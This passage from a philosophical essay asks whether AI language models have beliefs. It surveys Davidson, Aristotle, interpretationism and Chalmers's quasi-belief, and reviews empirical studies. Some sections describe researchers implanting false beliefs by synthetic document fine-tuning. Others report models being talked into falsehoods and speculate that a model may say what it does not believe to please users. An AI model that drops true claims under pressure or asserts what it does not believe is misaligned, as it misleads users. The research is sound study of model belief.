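The argument depends heavily on what training rewards. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and have children, and a false belief may sometimes do that better than a true one. Few people would conclude that there is nothing wrong with such a belief. Hofweber and colleagues therefore need to explain why training determines the standard for a model's internal states if evolution does not determine the standard for ours. Raters can also reward only what seems true to them, so the new standard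 might be to convince them.

Having truth as a standard is not enough for belief. A thermometer that shows 25 degrees in a cold room is defective because its reading is false, but it doesn't believe anything. One thing it lacks is a way to discover its error, so perhaps a believer must also be able to correct itself.

Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and so spread its pollen. Murphy argues that the wasp has no mistaken belief, because it just does what it does, whereas a man deceived by a similar plant could have thought he was with a woman. We may feel less sure if the wasp started to avoid the flower after a few disappointments, because it would then have changed its behaviour in response to what happened. A cat does the same when it stops watching a mousehole because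 the mouse has run out from behind the fridge. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that belief requires more than this.

### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Davidson holds in *Rational Animals* that an animal, or anything else, must have propositional attitudes to be rational. These are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. He declines to say which creatures have them, and leaves open whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

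He does argue that nothing without language has propositional attitudes. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs his main argument:

1. If something has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. Therefore, if something has propositional attitudes, it has language.

Davidson supports the second step with an example of surprise, which the blog Notes from the Wired retells. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you reach in and find nothing. You are surprised, which you would not be if you had no belief about the coin. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, you have to notice the contrast between what you believed and what you found. To do that, you have to think about your own belief, so you need the concept of belief.

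Davidson supports the third step with an argument he calls triangulation, which Murphy explains with monkeys. Two monkeys scream and climb a tree whenever they see a lion, and each learns to respond to the other's scream. Then, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can observe a response that doesn't fit the situation, and the monkeys may develop a way of reacting to such errors. A monkey living alone might make the same mistake and suffer for it, but Davidson thinks it could never understand that it had made a mistake, because it would need to communicate with others about a shared world to do so.

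Roskies replies that the argument depends on what "the concept of belief" means. In a demanding sense, having the concept requires understanding that another person can represent the world wrongly. To test for this, psychologists move a toy while another person is away, then ask a child who watched where that person will look for it. Most psychologists think that children pass such tests only at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and we don't doubt that they have beliefs, so the second step is false if the concept is understood this way. Some researchers report that infants of about fifteen months pass a version of the test that requires no speech. If they are right, the third step is false instead, because these infants have hardly any language.

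In a weaker sense, someone has the concept of belief if they grasp that the world can differ from how they take it to be. Davidson's use of surprise suggests that he meant something like this. Roskies answers with an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-old infants, more than a year away from talking, watched her place a toy behind a screen and then add another. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer when there was only one toy than when there were two. Experimenters have found similar effects in monkeys and other primates, which never learn to talk. If looking longer shows surprise, and surprise shows a grasp of the difference between belief and reality, then that grasp doesn't require language.

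An intermediate sense requires the ability to attribute mental states to others, but not necessarily an understanding of error. Roskies cites an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees approached food only when a dominant male could not see it, which suggests that they keep track of what others see. She admits that the evidence that animals attribute beliefs is weaker, and that they may need language to do so. But she finds no argument in Davidson that having beliefs requires that ability.

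Roskies concludes that the argument seems convincing because we read "concept of belief" weakly in the second step and strongly in the third. Each step then looks true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. She doesn't claim to have proved that animals have beliefs.

Roskies's objection to the demanding version is more convincing than her objection from surprise. It relies on our confidence that two-year-olds have beliefs, which few people will give up for a theory. The objection from surprise relies on a generous interpretation of how long infants look at a scene. An infant may look longer because the scene doesn't match what it expected, without thinking about its own expectation. Roskies suggests that the infant grasps the difference between belief and reality if it trusts its senses over its own representation when the two conflict. By that standard, a machine that replaced its prediction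 with a sensor reading would grasp the difference too. Davidson could say that neither the infant nor the machine is surprised in his sense, but he would then have to explain how to recognize surprise in a creature that can't report it.

Davidson has another argument, based on a dog that has chased a cat up a maple tree. We can't say whether the dog believes that the cat went up the maple or only that it went up the tree. If no particular belief is the right one to attribute, Davidson suggests, the dog has none. Roskies replies that language may not be the only thing that gives a thought definite content, and that our own beliefs may not always have definite content either. The same doubt could arise about an AI assistant that a user has told to play a sailor, since we may not know which of several beliefs to attribute to it. Such doubts make it hard to decide which belief to attribute, but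 they don't show that there is no belief.

If Davidson is right, a sentence that attributes a belief to a dog is false. He gives reasons for denying that dogs have beliefs, and his argument doesn't imply that the denial is senseless. The argument is surprising when used against an AI assistant, which, unlike a dog, can hold a conversation. But this ability doesn't show that the assistant has beliefs. On Roskies's account of what Davidson means by language, speakers use it to express their thoughts, so we can't establish that an assistant has language in this sense without first deciding whether it thinks.

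### The blind man and the stone

Some philosophers think that saying something has a belief is false if it could have had the belief but doesn't, and senseless if it isn't a candidate for having the belief. Similarly, neither a blind man nor a stone can see, but we call only the man blind. A person who has never heard of Lyon might have believed that Lyon is in France, so it is false to say that she does. These philosophers think it is senseless to say this of a stone, because a stone isn't a candidate for having the belief, and Glock says a brain isn't one either.

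According to Aristotle's *Categories*, we call something blind or toothless only if it lacks sight or teeth at the time when it should naturally have them. Aristotle calls such a lack a privation and distinguishes it from a plain negation. Some animals are born without teeth, and we don't call them toothless. A creature too young for sight is neither sighted nor blind. Two opposed terms, such as "blind" and "sighted", can therefore both fail to apply to a thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of contradiction. But Aristotle says that when one statement is the negation of another, one must be true and the other false.

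This distinction weakens the example for the philosophers who want to use it. "The stone is blind" is odd, but "The stone does not see" is a plain negation, and it is true, so "The stone sees" is false. If belief works the same way, some words should sound odd when applied to things that aren't candidates for belief, while the plain negation still makes sense. "Ignorant" is such a word. It is odd to call a stone ignorant of geography, but the stone certainly doesn't know where Lyon is. Hofweber and colleagues draw a similar line between a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, and a toaster, which they call arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They still say that the toaster is not rational.

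Wittgenstein seems to disagree with Aristotle here. His list of things we can say only of human beings and what behaves like them includes "sees" as well as "is blind", so on a strict reading it makes no sense even to say that a stone sees. In Glock's version, we can call something intelligent, truly or falsely, only if it can behave intelligently. But on the capacity approach, being intelligent is being able to behave intelligently. Everything we could meaningfully call intelligent would then be intelligent, so it could never be false to call something intelligent.

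Glock can avoid this result by distinguishing general abilities from particular ones. Perhaps something must be able to have beliefs before we can say, truly or falsely, that it believes that Lyon is in France. The claim that the station manager believes that Lyon is in Spain can then be false, because she has other beliefs. But the sentence "This machine can have beliefs" attributes the general ability. If it makes sense only when the machine has that ability, it can never be false. If it can be false, then at least one attribution makes sense when we apply it to a thing that lacks the general ability, and we need a reason to treat "It believes that Lyon is in France" differently.

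### What makes something a candidate

The distinction between lacking an ability and not being a candidate for it is real and affects what we find natural to say, even if it doesn't separate falsehood from nonsense. It is less clear what the distinction depends on. One possibility is the kind of thing in question. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle observes that a blind man and a mole lack sight in different senses. The man lacks what human beings normally have, while the mole lacks what animals normally have but moles do not. He also mentions a sense in which a plant lacks eyes. Whether the mole is missing something therefore depends on whether we compare it with moles or with animals in general, and we can't tell from the mole itself which comparison to make. An assistant likewise belongs to several kinds. If it has no beliefs, it lacks nothing compared with other computer programs, but it may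 lack something important compared with other things that answer questions about trains.

Another possibility is that a candidate for belief needs only the potential to acquire the relevant abilities. Unlike a stone, a newborn will learn to talk if people talk to her. Kenny takes the mind to be mainly a capacity to acquire abilities, so on his view a newborn has a mind before she can do much with it. But we need to distinguish what a thing can learn from what someone could build out of it. Manufacturers make chips from silicon, which they get from sand, but that doesn't make sand a candidate for belief. With machines, this distinction isn't always easy to draw.

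Our habits of speech may also decide whether a word applies. People say that kittens are born blind, and nobody seems confused, although Aristotle would say that a kitten with closed eyes is too young to be blind. But a habit can settle only which word we use. It doesn't change what the kitten can see, and a community that called stones blind would not have discovered that stones were missing anything.

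A thermostat is the simplest case for testing these answers. Its state varies with the temperature and can be wrong, for instance when someone puts a lamp beside it. It has only one way to respond and cannot detect the lamp, so anyone who thinks that belief requires self-correction will say that "It believes that the room is cold" is false. If an engineer added a second sensor across the room and a rule for what to do when the readings differ, that person might say that the device was a little closer to believing something. Someone with a less demanding account of belief may already think the sentence is true. These two people disagree about what belief requires, but both understand the sentence.

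A newborn can show that she is hungry, but nothing she does could show where she thinks a city is. The strictest form of the Nonsense View therefore implies that it is senseless to say either that she believes that Lyon is in France or that she doesn't. It seems much better to say that she doesn't believe it yet. A defender of the view can agree by appealing to her potential, which is the most natural reason for counting her as a candidate for belief. Aristotle's remark about creatures too young for sight explains why we still don't call her ignorant.

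A library can contain the information that Strasbourg is in France, but it is false that the library knows this, if we mean the building and its books and not the staff. Suppose it has an atlas from 1900 that puts Strasbourg in Germany and a modern one that puts it in France. A person who accepted both as descriptions of the present would have contradictory beliefs and a reason to give one of them up. The library is neither confused nor undecided, and it never acts for the reason that Strasbourg is in France. If the owners installed a robot librarian that consulted the atlases and threw out the old one, the robot would have that ability, but the building and its books still wouldn't know where Strasbourg is.

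A base model that its developers could retrain falls between the newborn and the library. It now puts Lyon in France or in Switzerland depending on the text it has to continue. After further training, it might give the same answer in every context, use that answer in planning trips, and withdraw it when shown evidence against it. This case differs from the library with its new robot because the retrained network is still the original one, with changed weights. The model won't improve unless someone trains it, but a child also needs other people to learn where Lyon is.

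If this potential makes the model a candidate, it already makes sense to say that the model believes that Lyon is in France, though the claim is false on a demanding account of belief. That would remove the difficulty about Monday's model, which the engineers turned into Friday's robot. But if a defender of the Nonsense View adopted this solution, nearly every base model would be a candidate, and he could no longer call such attributions senseless. If he says that retraining doesn't count because it changes the model too much, he has to explain how much change is too much, since growing up also changes a newborn's brain a great deal.

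## Whether present AI systems have these abilities

Researchers have tested language models for several of the abilities that philosophers say a believer must have. Most of the models they tested are older or smaller than the leading systems of December 2026, so those systems may not have the weaknesses the researchers found.

### Telling belief from fact

On Davidson's view, a believer has to grasp that someone can believe what is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 language models can distinguish belief from fact, using 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks about it, as in "I believe that Lyon is in Switzerland. Do I believe that Lyon is in Switzerland?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about what the user believes. When the stated belief was false, the models answered correctly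 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as Mary.

The later version in Nature Machine Intelligence, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent when the user's belief was true to 64.4 percent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), the models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of acknowledging the belief. Models released since May 2024 were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. But when the belief belonged to a third person, Mary, their accuracy was only 1.6 percent lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

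A model that could not separate belief from fact should also fail on questions about Mary's beliefs, so the problem seems to lie in how models respond to the user. People rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, and an assistant may take the question as a request to check the fact. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) fits this explanation. It replaces the single verb "believe" with 18 different verbs, compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking, and finds that performance depends on the phrasing.

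There is also evidence that the ability grows with model size. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 open-weight models, in which the larger models were more sensitive to what a character in a story could know. But failing such tests would not show that a model has no beliefs, since two-year-olds fail similar ones.

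### Asserting and believing

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, because it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained in 1942 that a person who asserts something implies that she believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognize this connection. They turned 200 propositions into sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked 12 models (11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5) whether a speaker made sense in saying them.

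Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do. They accepted Robin's remark less often than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more often than the contradiction "The side gate is closed, but it isn't." Rewording the remark did not make it more acceptable, but changing the situation did. If Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds her own comment, she has not asserted that the gate is closed, so the remark is no longer odd. In this situation, the models' acceptance of the remark rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For a sentence that was never odd, acceptance rose by 6 and 15 points, respectively.

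Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each of twelve situations. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and had it rate how likely each situation was. The two sets of ratings often did not match. In one kind of situation, for example, Robin has seen the engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Several models, including Haiku, ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when told that she had made a remark of this form, they counted this situation as a possible explanation. Haiku and the Qwen models also named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences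 and apply a rule they recall.

This may be right, but the mismatch is weak evidence for it. A person might not expect Robin to say such a thing, yet still conclude after hearing it that the skywalk is the least strange explanation. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. All the remarks in the experiment are Robin's, so it tests how models interpret other speakers' assertions, not whether a model's own assertions depend on anything it believes.

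### Holding a view under pressure

If an assistant says that Lyon is in France, then agrees a minute later that it is in Switzerland because the user sounds hurt, it is hard to say which it believes. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five claims that people seldom give up, among them that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tried to talk eight models available in October 2025 out of these claims, and then eight successors in February 2026, with five runs for each model and claim. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that the model was only repeating its training data and so knew nothing, but gave no evidence against the claims.

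Every model gave way at least once. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and personal appeals were enough. When a user asked one DeepSeek model to take a risk "just between us", it answered that the Earth is flat. Some of the newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and pointed out what was wrong with them, but gave way to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was "merely distributional weight", meaning a product of the statistics of their training data, and then that they could not justify rejecting the false claim. The most resistant gave way only after the researchers began to criticize their style of arguing.

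The results are less dramatic than they sound, because a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or merely suspended judgement in at least one of five runs. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often models gave way, and they did not test people. They infer only that these claims are not core beliefs for these models, and say their argument need not settle whether models have beliefs at all.

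People also lose arguments with sceptics. A student may leave a seminar saying that she doesn't know whether the Earth is round, and then book a flight as if it were. She still has the belief. She could also have said that she had no answer to the argument but was sure the Earth was round anyway. Sokol and colleagues report that no model gave this reply when it gave in. To find out whether a model has changed its view or only its words, we would need to see what it does afterwards, for instance when someone asks it to plan a flight.

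### Facts that researchers implant

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined both what models say about a claim and how they use it. They tried to make models believe falsehoods, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. In their most successful method, synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar texts that take the falsehood for granted. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They compared this method with two others, stating the falsehood in a prompt and editing the network's weights directly.

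They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They tested whether the model used the falsehood in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. They also tested whether it stuck to the falsehood when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those it has for true statements. The 24 falsehoods ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

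The model used falsehoods from a prompt in its tasks but often dropped them when challenged. It usually kept to falsehoods from the documents, even when told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and it defended them through a four-turn debate with another model. Giving a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more time to think made almost no difference. Models kept to the most blatant falsehoods less consistently. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as the mistake when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

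We may not know what to say about this last model, but the same is true of a man who calls astrology rubbish yet won't sign a contract until he has read his horoscope. We are unsure what he believes, and we don't conclude from this that it is senseless to attribute beliefs to him.

Because training a new model for every falsehood is slow, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever appears between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the tagged fact placed before each document, and then tested it on false facts that were not in its training. On simple questions, its "belief rate" was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. It was easier to argue out of these claims than a model trained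 on documents about a single claim.

An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it agreed with the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The original model's answers often agreed with the fact too, but they nearly always mentioned its source, which explains much of the model's low score. Not mentioning the source is a questionable requirement for belief. A woman who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" probably believes that it does, though she may be avoiding committing herself to the claim.

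### Looking inside the network

Developers can train a model to say almost anything, so researchers also look for beliefs inside the network. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

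*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) illustrates the method with Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes of its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The probes might have computed the position from traces of the moves, even if the model did not keep track of the board, so the researchers also edited the activations as if a piece had changed colour. The model's choice of moves changed accordingly. Other researchers have used probes to recover a rough map of the world's cities from Llama-2 models, which were trained only on text.

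Goldstein and Levinstein compare such findings with the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state counts as a representation only if it carries information about the world, affects behaviour, supports reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, or results from something like natural selection. They conclude that language models meet all five conditions and have robust internal representations.

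But a representation need not be a belief. We can picture Lyon on the coast without believing it is there. A probe for belief has to detect whether the network takes a statement to be true, and this has proved much harder than reading a game board. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) examined two methods. Azaria and Mitchell train a probe on statements labelled true or false, while Burns and colleagues try to distinguish true statements from false ones without labels. Levinstein and Herrmann report that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways." If a probe works only on statements like those it was trained on, it may have found something that merely accompanied truth in the examples. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue, on conceptual grounds, that these methods would be unlikely to find a model's beliefs even if it had some.

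Slocum and colleagues ran into related problems. Their standard truth probe classified most implanted falsehoods as true, including those from a prompt, which the model gave up when challenged. They then trained a stricter probe to tell implanted falsehoods from real truths. It identified all but the most plausible falsehoods, but it responded partly to how ordinary a text seemed. The synthetic documents contain more words for surprise than normal web pages do, so the probe may partly have been detecting their style. They therefore warn that a model can represent a claim differently from known truths without disbelieving it.

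Sutradhar and Roger used another tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. When the tag contained a falsehood, words like "false" and "wrong" came up often in the original model, but in the trained model they came up no more often than for a true statement. This is some evidence that the trained model was not merely acting as if the claim were true, though the absence of "false" does not establish that the network takes the claim to be true.

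### Do chatbots use what they know?

A network might represent the rules of chess accurately and still not use them when it plays. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' knowledge is disconnected from their behaviour in this way. He grants that they know things in the loose sense in which a book contains knowledge. But he thinks that an intelligent agent's behaviour must depend on what it knows, so that if its knowledge had been different, its behaviour would have been too, and that chatbots don't meet this condition. The condition is close to Hyman's idea of being guided by a fact.

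Broersen points out that a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. He also got one to agree that it ought to comply with special requests from users, then asked it to stop responding, which it could not do. People contradict themselves too, but he says that a person who notices will give a reason or an excuse and change either her mind or her conduct. The chatbot apologizes because it was trained to, and often repeats the mistake.

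Broersen's more fundamental argument is a thought experiment about a model trained on chess books that describe the rules wrongly but record only legal games. The model would presumably state the wrong rules and play by the right ones, with no sign of conflict. He infers that nothing in a chatbot connects what it says about chess with how it plays. He thinks the two usually agree in existing chatbots only because they agree in the texts people write.

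This inference is doubtful. Someone could build a car whose speedometer isn't connected to the wheels, but that wouldn't show that other cars' speedometers are disconnected. What a network learns depends on its training texts, and if the rules and the games agree in those texts, the network may learn to use the same representation for both. The illegal moves show that the connection sometimes fails, but it could still usually work.

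The experiments with implanted facts come close to Broersen's test. When Slocum and colleagues changed what a model said about baking cakes, the code it wrote for ovens changed too. The coding tasks were very unlike the documents used to implant the facts, and implanted falsehoods also affected estimates several steps removed from them. This makes it harder for Broersen to answer that the documents altered the statements and the code separately. The experiment with the inverse cube law is better evidence for Broersen, because that model calculated with a law that it elsewhere identified as false.

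Broersen also assumes that a chatbot can act only by displaying characters on a screen, which is not true of agents connected to other software. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write a plan, carry it out across many files, run tests and try again when something fails. If someone changed a line in the plan, the agent would probably act differently. Broersen grants in a note that when a prompt tells a chatbot how to behave, its behaviour is based on declarative knowledge, though he thinks this creates new opportunities for a disconnect. The agent's written plan works much like such a prompt.

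Giving an AI system tools does not fully answer the objection that what it knows has no influence on what it does, because an agent could report that a train is cancelled and book it anyway. We would have to change the timetable in many ways and see whether the agent's reports and bookings change together. If they did, the objection would be hard to maintain.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. They note that an agent's goals come from its user and that its memory may not last beyond one session. The point about goals seems weak, since an employee who does what her boss asks still has beliefs about how to do it. They worry more that a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps a single aim,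 such as pleasing the user, explains the changes, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. They think both ideas need more research.

### What a test can settle

If the model in these experiments had written code setting the oven to 350 °F after its training, Slocum and colleagues would have reported that it did not believe the documents. If a result can count against "The model believes that one bakes cakes at 450 °F", the sentence seems to be a claim that could be false. Levinstein and Herrmann also treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question.

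A critic can reply that the researchers have defined a new property and used an old word for it. We could call a number green if it leaves a remainder of two when divided by five. Anyone could then check that "Two is green" is true and "Three is green" is false, but we would have learned nothing about the colours of numbers. Sutradhar and Roger say that when they write that a model believes a fact, they mean that it "behaves as if it does", so a critic can accept every figure in their paper and still deny that they measure belief.

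The critic is right that a test can give a sentence a sense other than the one in dispute. But the comparison with green numbers is unfair, because remainders have nothing to do with colour, whereas we do judge what people believe partly by whether they rely on a claim in new situations and stand by it when challenged. The researchers also don't treat a high score as all they mean by belief. In one experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for the kind of answers their belief rate counts, and they warn that its high score may therefore overstate how deeply it believes the facts. This warning would be pointless if believing a fact just meant getting a high score.

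A better comparison for the critic is with temperature, since 37 °C is a sign of health in a person but not in a bath. Similarly, relying on a claim and defending it may be signs of belief only in something we already have reason to regard as a believer. A defender can answer that a bath shares only one feature with a healthy person, while the experiments test for many features of belief, including some inside the network. The experiments can establish which of these features a given model has, and whether it keeps them when someone argues with it or changes its task. The two sides could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether the features amount to belief, and more experiments of the same kind would not resolve that disagreement.

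## Readings on which the attributions make sense

The remaining disagreement is about what belief is. On some accounts, an assistant that behaves in the right ways literally believes that Lyon is in France. Other people also say that the assistant believes this, but they mean something weaker by "believes" or treat the remark as part of a game.

### Belief as what explains behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Its best-known defenders are Dennett and Davidson. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a good explanation makes predictions that are accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. A desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of an apple's fall, because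 we can't predict when the apple will have that desire. If a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will want less after several cups and more tomorrow. Atomic physics might in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

Lederman and Mahowald apply the tests to a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. When someone asks what Lu is like, it may reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training data explain this reply too, but we can't use them in practice to predict the next one. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, it would be false that it believed anything about Lu, and if its answers did so on every subject, it would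 have no beliefs at all.

People can also be mistaken about which explanation is good. Someone who chats with ELIZA for an hour may be sure that it has beliefs, but according to Lederman and Mahowald, we can better predict its replies, including its mistakes, by treating it as a lookup table. They claim that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, but they don't claim that interpretationism is true.

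They also give an argument that doesn't assume interpretationism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts using the name. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for someone, so the model would need an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that a model's output is meaningless, can reply that the name refers to nobody and that readers merely guess whom it fits. So only people who already think the model's words mean something have reason to treat the example as evidence that models have intentions.

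Critics often complain that interpretationism attributes minds to too many things. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it over-ascribes mental states to artificial systems, and Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer wants to win. A different objection seems to me a more serious test of the theory because it concerns people as well as machines.

 

Suppose engineers built a tool that could predict each of an assistant's answers from its weights in a second. The tool would be more accurate than an explanation based on beliefs and just as easy to use, and the assistant would seem to have lost its beliefs although nothing in it had changed. According to Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Dennett held that talk of beliefs picks out "real patterns" in the world that we would miss without such talk. Those patterns would still exist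 after the tool was built. This is a good answer, but it makes belief depend more on whether the pattern exists than on how easy the explanation is to use.

### Beliefs as traits

A person is an extravert if they act and react as extraverts do, whatever in the brain produces this. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel thinks that belief works the same way. He calls his view superficialism because it holds that what someone believes depends on facts near the surface and not on the architecture underneath. A woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. She will also feel revolted when she sees a pair. Interpretationism is superficialist too, but Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as well as behaviour among the surface facts.

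On his account, therefore, the sentence "the assistant believes that Lyon is in France" is plainly true only if the assistant has suitable experiences as well as suitable answers. If it gives the answers but experiences nothing, it is at best an in-between case. The sentence still makes sense in such a case, just as "he is bald" makes sense when said of a borderline bald man. If the assistant experiences nothing and its answers about Lyon are also erratic, the sentence is false.

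Schwitzgebel defends his view by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose Trina believes a pair of dungarees is hideous, and Jordan acts, thinks and feels exactly as she does but has a very different internal architecture. If we reserved "believes" for Trina, we would need another word for what she and Jordan have in common, and that word would soon be the more useful one. Some philosophers object that a scientific account should describe the internal states that produce the behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would cover only human beings, or mammals, when we also want to talk about aliens and machines.

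Schwitzgebel's argument can be used against his own requirement of experience. A nurse who works with a robot will want a word for what it has in common with a colleague who knows where the pills are, whether or not the robot feels anything. By the same reasoning, that word may be more useful than one that requires experience. Schwitzgebel can answer that we care about what our friends feel, not just what they will do. But he has no strong objection to a version of superficialism based on behaviour alone, and he thinks insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned.

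### Starting from what anyone can see

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start with the observation that if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. They argue, without relying on a theory of belief, that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They add that answering a question is an action, and that actions require intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

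On this reading, Nina's sentence about Lyon means just what it would mean if she said it of a station manager, and the same kinds of evidence count against it. This is what she was trying to say with "literally, as I do". Cappelen and Dever treat the connections between answering, knowing and believing as reasonable steps that further evidence could overturn, not as definitions.

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to infer knowledge from correct answers, and a sceptic may add that "understands the question" assumes what needs proving. Cappelen and Dever accept that evidence can be too close to the conclusion. For example, a prosecutor trying to prove first-degree murder can't offer as evidence that Jones murdered Smith with malice aforethought. But they reply that people without a theory readily say that ChatGPT understands and answers them, and that no starting point will satisfy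 every sceptic.

"Answers" has an undemanding sense in which a pocket calculator reliably answers sums, though few people think that it knows any arithmetic. If this is all that answering involves, the observation that ChatGPT answers questions is true but doesn't show that it knows anything. If answering requires understanding, the inference to knowledge is much safer, but the sceptic will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT answering in this sense. Cappelen and Dever can point out that ChatGPT also explains and corrects its answers, which a calculator doesn't. That is evidence of understanding, and a sceptic who rejects it needs to say what better evidence would be.

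### Quasi-belief

Chalmers sets the dispute aside by introducing a new word. A system has a quasi-belief that Lyon is in France if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists offer the same condition as an account of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether a system with the quasi-belief also has the belief. The claim that the assistant quasi-believes that Lyon is in France is false if its answers are too erratic to interpret in this way, but Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough.

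Even a strict defender of the Nonsense View can understand "quasi-believes" if we define it so that "believes" applies only to people. The assistant quasi-believes that Lyon is in France if it answers and acts the way a person who believed this would. Someone who finds talk of machine belief senseless might otherwise suspect that "quasi-believes" is senseless too, because its original definition contains "believes".

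Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we must eventually determine whether a language model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Congdon adds that ELIZA could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree.

The prefix "quasi-" postpones the question of whether a system really has beliefs, which is sometimes what a speaker wants. A user who needs to know which day the assistant will book can ask what it quasi-believes about the date without settling whether it believes anything. ELIZA is a harder case, because Chalmers has to say which interpretations are appropriate. He could use Lederman and Mahowald's tests, which ELIZA fails. Saying that models have *only* quasi-beliefs is misleading, because it denies that they have beliefs, and the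 definition of quasi-belief gives no reason to deny that.

### A technical sense

Researchers can also give "believes" a technical sense by listing what they will test. Schwitzgebel proposes the word "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that requires no conscious experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets five conditions:

- It consistently says so when asked.
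- It frequently says so when the point is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter.
- It keeps to all this unless it receives new evidence.

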